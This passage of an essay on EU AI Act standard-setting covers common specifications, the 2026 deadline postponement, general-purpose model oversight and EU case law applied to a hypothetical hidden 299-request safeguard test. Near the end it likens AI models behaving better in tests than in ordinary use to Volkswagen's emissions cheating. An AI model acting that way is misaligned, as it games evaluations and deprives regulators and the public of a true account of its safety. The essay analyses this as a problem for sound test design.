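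- no European standards body accepted the request
- the bodies missed the deadline
- the standards do too little about fundamental rights
- the standards do not comply with the request.

The second condition is that the Official Journal cites no standard covering the requirements, and that the Commission does not expect it to cite one "within a reasonable period". This is probably the harder condition to meet. Suppose CEN and CENELEC are a year late but promise a standard in three months. They have missed the deadline, but the Commission would have trouble arguing that no citation is coming. A standards body can therefore delay a government specification for some time by repeatedly promising that its own standard is nearly finished.

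The second condition also stops the Commission from using Article 41 to replace a standard it has already cited. If officials discovered that a cited test was useless, they would have to withdraw the citation before using Article 41. For high-risk systems, the power covers only the requirements in one section of the Act, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Quality management is in the next section, so the Commission could not have used Article 41 to replace EN 18286.

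Once both conditions hold, the Commission must inform a committee of national standardisation officials before it prepares a draft. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, small companies, academics and civil society. CEN and CENELEC are permanent members of the forum, so they are consulted on the text that would replace their own. National governments then vote on the draft in another committee and can block it by a qualified majority.

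A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard, but the rules for departing from them differ. Under Article 41's equivalence clause, a provider that does not follow a common specification must "duly justify" that its solution meets the requirements to a level at least equivalent to the specification. If the example rule were a common specification, a developer could replace the 299 requests with a better test but could not go back to 50 by arguing that 50 satisfied the Act's general wording.

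The override is also temporary. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the matching part of its own specification. Under the Article, government standards therefore fill gaps until professionals produce their own. The Article has no provision for keeping a government test because it is better, although the Commission could protect a better test in practice by refusing to cite a weaker standard.

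### Why the Commission did not use the power

In its response of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was concerned about the delays but was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Ombudsman acknowledged the response in a May 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

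There were practical reasons too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*, the power applied only from 2 August 2026, the same day most high-risk duties were due to begin. The Commission had itself insisted that any substitute be ready by the time companies had to comply. It could have prepared drafts earlier but could not have given companies a usable specification before that date. The remaining standards were also due by the end of 2026, so it is doubtful that the second condition of Article 41 would have been met.

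Officials would probably also have run into the disagreements that were delaying JTC 21. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, describes how CEN and CENELEC cut stages from their procedure in late 2025 and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and officials writing a specification in Brussels would have had to settle the same questions with less experience of building the systems.

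Legislators moved the deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the change to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. The high-risk duties now apply as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
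| **Regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) calls the reasons for the postponement operational rather than political. They were operational in that nobody could have enforced the rules properly in August 2026, but legislators also made a political choice. They could have made companies comply with general wording or pressed the Commission to write specifications. Instead, they left people without the Act's protection for up to 16 more months.

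The delay will also have an effect after the new dates pass. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a weak system therefore has a reason to launch it before the duties begin and avoid significant design changes afterward.

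The legislators improved on the Commission's proposal in one respect. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, with a final date as a backstop. According to Legal 500, the adopted dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of standards. A delay by JTC 21 therefore no longer postpones the duties automatically, although legislators have already postponed them in response to one.

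### Faster and more open standard-setting

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole standardisation system. KAN, a German occupational safety body that follows standardisation, had reported in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the revision would form part of a wider European Product Act. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it may fall back on common specifications. Companies could use interim drafts to help show conformity. Other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or very specialised, and the Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications.

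The last two changes matter most for AI testing, because the expertise is largely outside CEN and CENELEC. A specialist evaluator's protocol might gain legal effect without first going through a committee that has no experience testing frontier models. The Commission expects the measures together to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That would be an improvement for batteries or construction products, but four years is far too long for a set of test requests that may need replacing every year. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the reform.

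Common specifications have critics even as a fallback. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that extending them to more laws before the general reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also pointed to an unresolved copyright problem, since somebody may own the passages that the Commission wants to copy from a private standard into its own free specification.

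#### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not see who was taking part. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal other attendees' identities or employers without consent. The Commission could not supply the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The standards bodies' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

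The Commission defended the committee's balance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That share is hard to check because nobody publishes the experts' employers. The "independents" category is also weaker evidence of balance than it sounds, since a consultant may have clients. The campaigners wanted consultants to disclose theirs.

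They also wanted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the technical knowledge. It is right about that, but members could instead be required to disclose their employers, which would exclude nobody. An AI company's engineer can help write a good test, and readers who know where the engineer works can judge the test for themselves.

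The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged it to press those bodies to open up their procedures and made several suggestions, though she cannot order the Commission to comply. She announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

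### A separate route for general-purpose models

The example rule concerns a general-purpose model, so most of the provisions for high-risk systems would not help a regulator impose it. Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission must first request a harmonised standard on the subject, and its 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. The Commission would have to request a standard for testing general-purpose models' safeguards, then wait for the standards bodies to refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard.

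Providers of general-purpose models meanwhile rely on the Code of Practice. The Act originally let the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that carries out an EU law. Regulation 2026/1744 removed that power. According to its preamble, formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code that it finds adequate.

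Article 56(9) gives the Commission a stronger power. It may adopt common rules for carrying out the providers' duties if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, finds the code inadequate. This seems to be the most direct legal route to the example rule. The Commission could find that the code does too little on safeguard testing, then require 299 requests in an implementing act, subject to a vote by national governments. It would have to explain why it was reversing its August 2025 finding that the code was adequate.

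The Commission can also test a model itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Article does not prevent those experts from sending 299 hidden requests. One bad answer would be evidence that the provider had failed to assess or reduce a risk, though it would not automatically stop the model. The Commission can then require the provider to fix the problem, and can restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine these providers, as Legal 500 notes.

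| Instrument | Author | Legal effect | May a developer use another method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmonised standard** | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity once cited | Yes, if it meets the law |
| **Common specification** | Commission | Presumption of conformity | Yes, if at least equivalent |
| **Code of practice** | Independent experts, with industry taking part | Accepted way to show compliance, without the presumption | Yes, if adequate |
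| **Common rules under Article 56(9)** | Commission | Binding | Only if the rules allow it |
| **Evaluation under Article 92** | AI Office or its experts | Evidence about one model | No |

An evaluation is the quickest of these for dealing with a single worrying model, but the least useful for telling other developers what to do. If the AI Office kept using the same hidden test without publishing a pass mark, developers would soon treat the test as a standard, even though nobody had consulted them or voted on it. The Commission could avoid that by publishing the sample size, the marking guide and the result that would lead it to act.

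### When a private standard becomes law

EU courts have had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards, because private bodies write them but they affect the public. In the leading case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings of a building in Dublin cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether it had the power to interpret that standard.

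The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. Although a private body had written the standard, it had done so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference. The Court also held that the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, an AI company that follows a cited standard could still lose a contract case over a faulty system.

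The Commission tightened its supervision after the ruling. It revised its template for standards requests, wrote guidance for officials on checking standards, and moved citations from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series. If a standard is part of the law, the Commission is partly responsible for a bad one, so it has a reason to examine standards more carefully, which probably takes longer.

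In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused on the ground that CEN sells its standards and disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

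The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. That follows from the Court's reasoning, but it means the public can read a test only after the chance to influence it has mostly passed. The October reform would put the right of free access into legislation and create public repositories for the standards.

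If the 299 hidden test requests were part of a cited standard, this case law would let anybody ask to see them, and commercial secrecy would be no defence. The EU's access law has a separate exception for public security, which no competing public interest can override, and requests about nerve agents would surely qualify. A drafter would still do better to keep the requests out of the legal text. The standard could instead set out how experts write, sample and mark them.

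#### Cigarettes and an unrealistic test

In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a Dutch foundation against youth smoking challenged a test that measured the right substances inaccurately. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. In the test, a machine smokes the cigarette with these holes open. Smokers partly cover them with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more than the machine records.

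The foundation and its allies asked the Dutch product safety authority to test cigarettes as people actually smoke them and to take brands that exceeded the legal limits off the market. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The foundation argued, among other things, that the tobacco industry had helped write the ISO methods.

The Court of Justice upheld the law, holding that legislators may refer to a private standard and that industry participation does not by itself invalidate the resulting test. The Court declined to judge the law's validity using studies published after legislators adopted it in 2014. But the EU had never published the ISO methods in its Official Journal. Under the principle of legal certainty, an unpublished standard can bind tobacco companies, which have access to it through national standards bodies, but not the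 public at large. If the ISO methods did not bind the foundation, the Rotterdam court had to consider whether the laboratories' method was suitable for measuring what a cigarette emits when used as intended.

AI evaluators face much the same problem when a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use. The case shows the risk of writing one method into legislation, because later evidence that the method misleads may not be enough to overturn it. The law should therefore also require the regulator to revise the test. The unusual outcome on publication also shows that a secret or costly standard may bind the companies that have it without binding anyone else.

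### How far the courts defer on science

*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) is the best guide to what would happen if the Commission imposed the example rule against expert advice. Farmers were adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. Denmark had banned this use, fearing that bacteria would become resistant and that related medicines would stop working in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The member states, acting through the Council, banned it throughout the EU anyway, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

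The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. When the science is complex, judges ask only whether the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly went beyond its discretion. Under the precautionary principle, an institution may act before anyone has proved the danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It must first obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

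The institutions could reject their committee's conclusion because scientists, despite their expertise, have no political responsibility for deciding what risk society should accept. But the institutions had to explain why they rejected it, and their reasoning had to be at least as scientifically rigorous as the committee's. They met that test partly by relying on evidence in the committee's report.

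If the EU's panel of independent AI experts advised that 50 requests were enough, the Commission could still require 299, but it would have to answer the panel with technical evidence, such as results from running both tests on the same models. Citing the gravity of bioterrorism would not be enough. Because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, the Commission might also have to explain why a less burdensome rule, such as 473 requests with one failure allowed, would not achieve its aim. Judges give institutions considerable discretion on that question too.

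### The car emissions case

The EU courts have come closest to reviewing a pass mark in a case about diesel cars. In 2007 the European Parliament and the Council set a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for the newest class of diesel cars. Manufacturers showed compliance in a laboratory test, under conditions so unrealistic that many cars emitted several times as much on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to detect the test and reduce their emissions during it.

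The EU introduced road tests with portable measuring equipment. The Commission was worried that this equipment was less precise and that manufacturers needed time to redesign their cars, so in 2016 it multiplied the limit of 80 mg/km by a "conformity factor" for the road tests. The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 mg/km, and would later fall to 1.5, which allowed 120. The limit stayed at 80 in the legislation and in the laboratory test. Parliament narrowly declined to veto the measure.

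Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to clean up their air, asked the General Court to annul the factors. They had to show that the rule concerned them directly, so they pointed to an EU law that stopped national authorities from restricting the use of approved cars. They argued that if a car that emitted 168 mg/km counted as compliant, a city could no longer keep it off its streets.

In December 2018 the General Court accepted this argument and ruled for the cities. Parliament and the Council had made the 80 mg/km limit an essential part of the law, and had let the Commission change only non-essential parts, such as test procedures. A car allowed to emit 168 mg/km in a realistic test did not have to meet the 80 mg/km limit, so the Commission had changed the limit while claiming to adjust the test. The court annulled the factors but left them in force temporarily so the Commission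 could replace them.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice reversed the judgment without deciding whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factors. It read the law on approved cars as a ban on obstacles to their sale and registration, which left cities free to restrict traffic, including by keeping out polluting cars, to protect their air. The 2016 rule therefore did not change the cities' legal position, so they could not sue. By the time the Court ruled, the 168 mg figure no longer applied to new passenger cars.

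The General Court's reasoning is still useful to drafters, even though it has no legal force. Suppose EU legislators set a tolerated failure rate of 1% for dangerous requests, and the Commission multiplied it by 2.1 because tests in realistic settings are less precise. The tolerated rate would become 2.1%, and the number of clean results needed to support it would fall from 299 to 142. If measurements are uncertain, the legislature should state in advance how much the Commission may adjust the limit to account for that uncertainty.

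### Who can sue, and what the judges will read

An American court might well have reached the merits of the cities' case. American plaintiffs must show an injury that a ruling could remedy, and cities, states, unions and trade associations often can. In the EU, member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge an EU measure without showing any special interest. Anyone else must generally be the measure's addressee or show that it changes their own legal position, and harm to health or to a city's air is not enough. The deadline is about two months.

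Outsiders can reach the Court of Justice indirectly, through a national court. The cigarette foundation challenged a Dutch authority in a Dutch court, which then referred questions to the Court of Justice. This route could work for high-risk AI systems, most of which national authorities supervise. It is much less promising for general-purpose models because only the Commission enforces the rules for them, so there will often be no national decision to challenge.

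This makes it easier for developers to contest a test that holds back safe models than for the likely victims to contest one that passes dangerous models. A developer that the Commission fines, or whose model it withdraws, can sue as the addressee of the decision, and the Court can change the amount of a fine as well as cancel it. A developer would also have a fair argument that binding common rules concern it directly. A hospital that feared cyberattacks, or a city near a laboratory, would probably have no direct action against a test that let dangerous models through, and would depend on a government or Parliament to sue. American law has a milder version of this bias, since a group that only fears a dangerous model may also fail to show an injury.

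EU institutions also have to explain less in writing than American agencies do. They must state the reasons for a general measure, but the statement can be fairly brief, and unlike American agencies, they have no general duty to answer each significant comment. If the Commission failed to discuss one developer's calculation of marking errors, EU courts could probably still uphold its measure, whereas an American court would strike down a rule for the same omission.

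European judges are not always lenient, however. The *Pfizer* judgment examines the scientific evidence in detail, and an institution that has no proper risk assessment, or that dismisses its own experts, can lose. The General Court was also strict about the limits of the Commission's power over car emissions, but the Court of Justice later held that nobody in the case was entitled to raise the question. A Commission official drafting the example rule should therefore worry most about the legal basis and the expert assessment, while an American official should worry at least as much about the public comments. Because the European official has less reason to fear a lawsuit from the public, it is more important to publish the test results and let outsiders criticise them before the rule takes effect.
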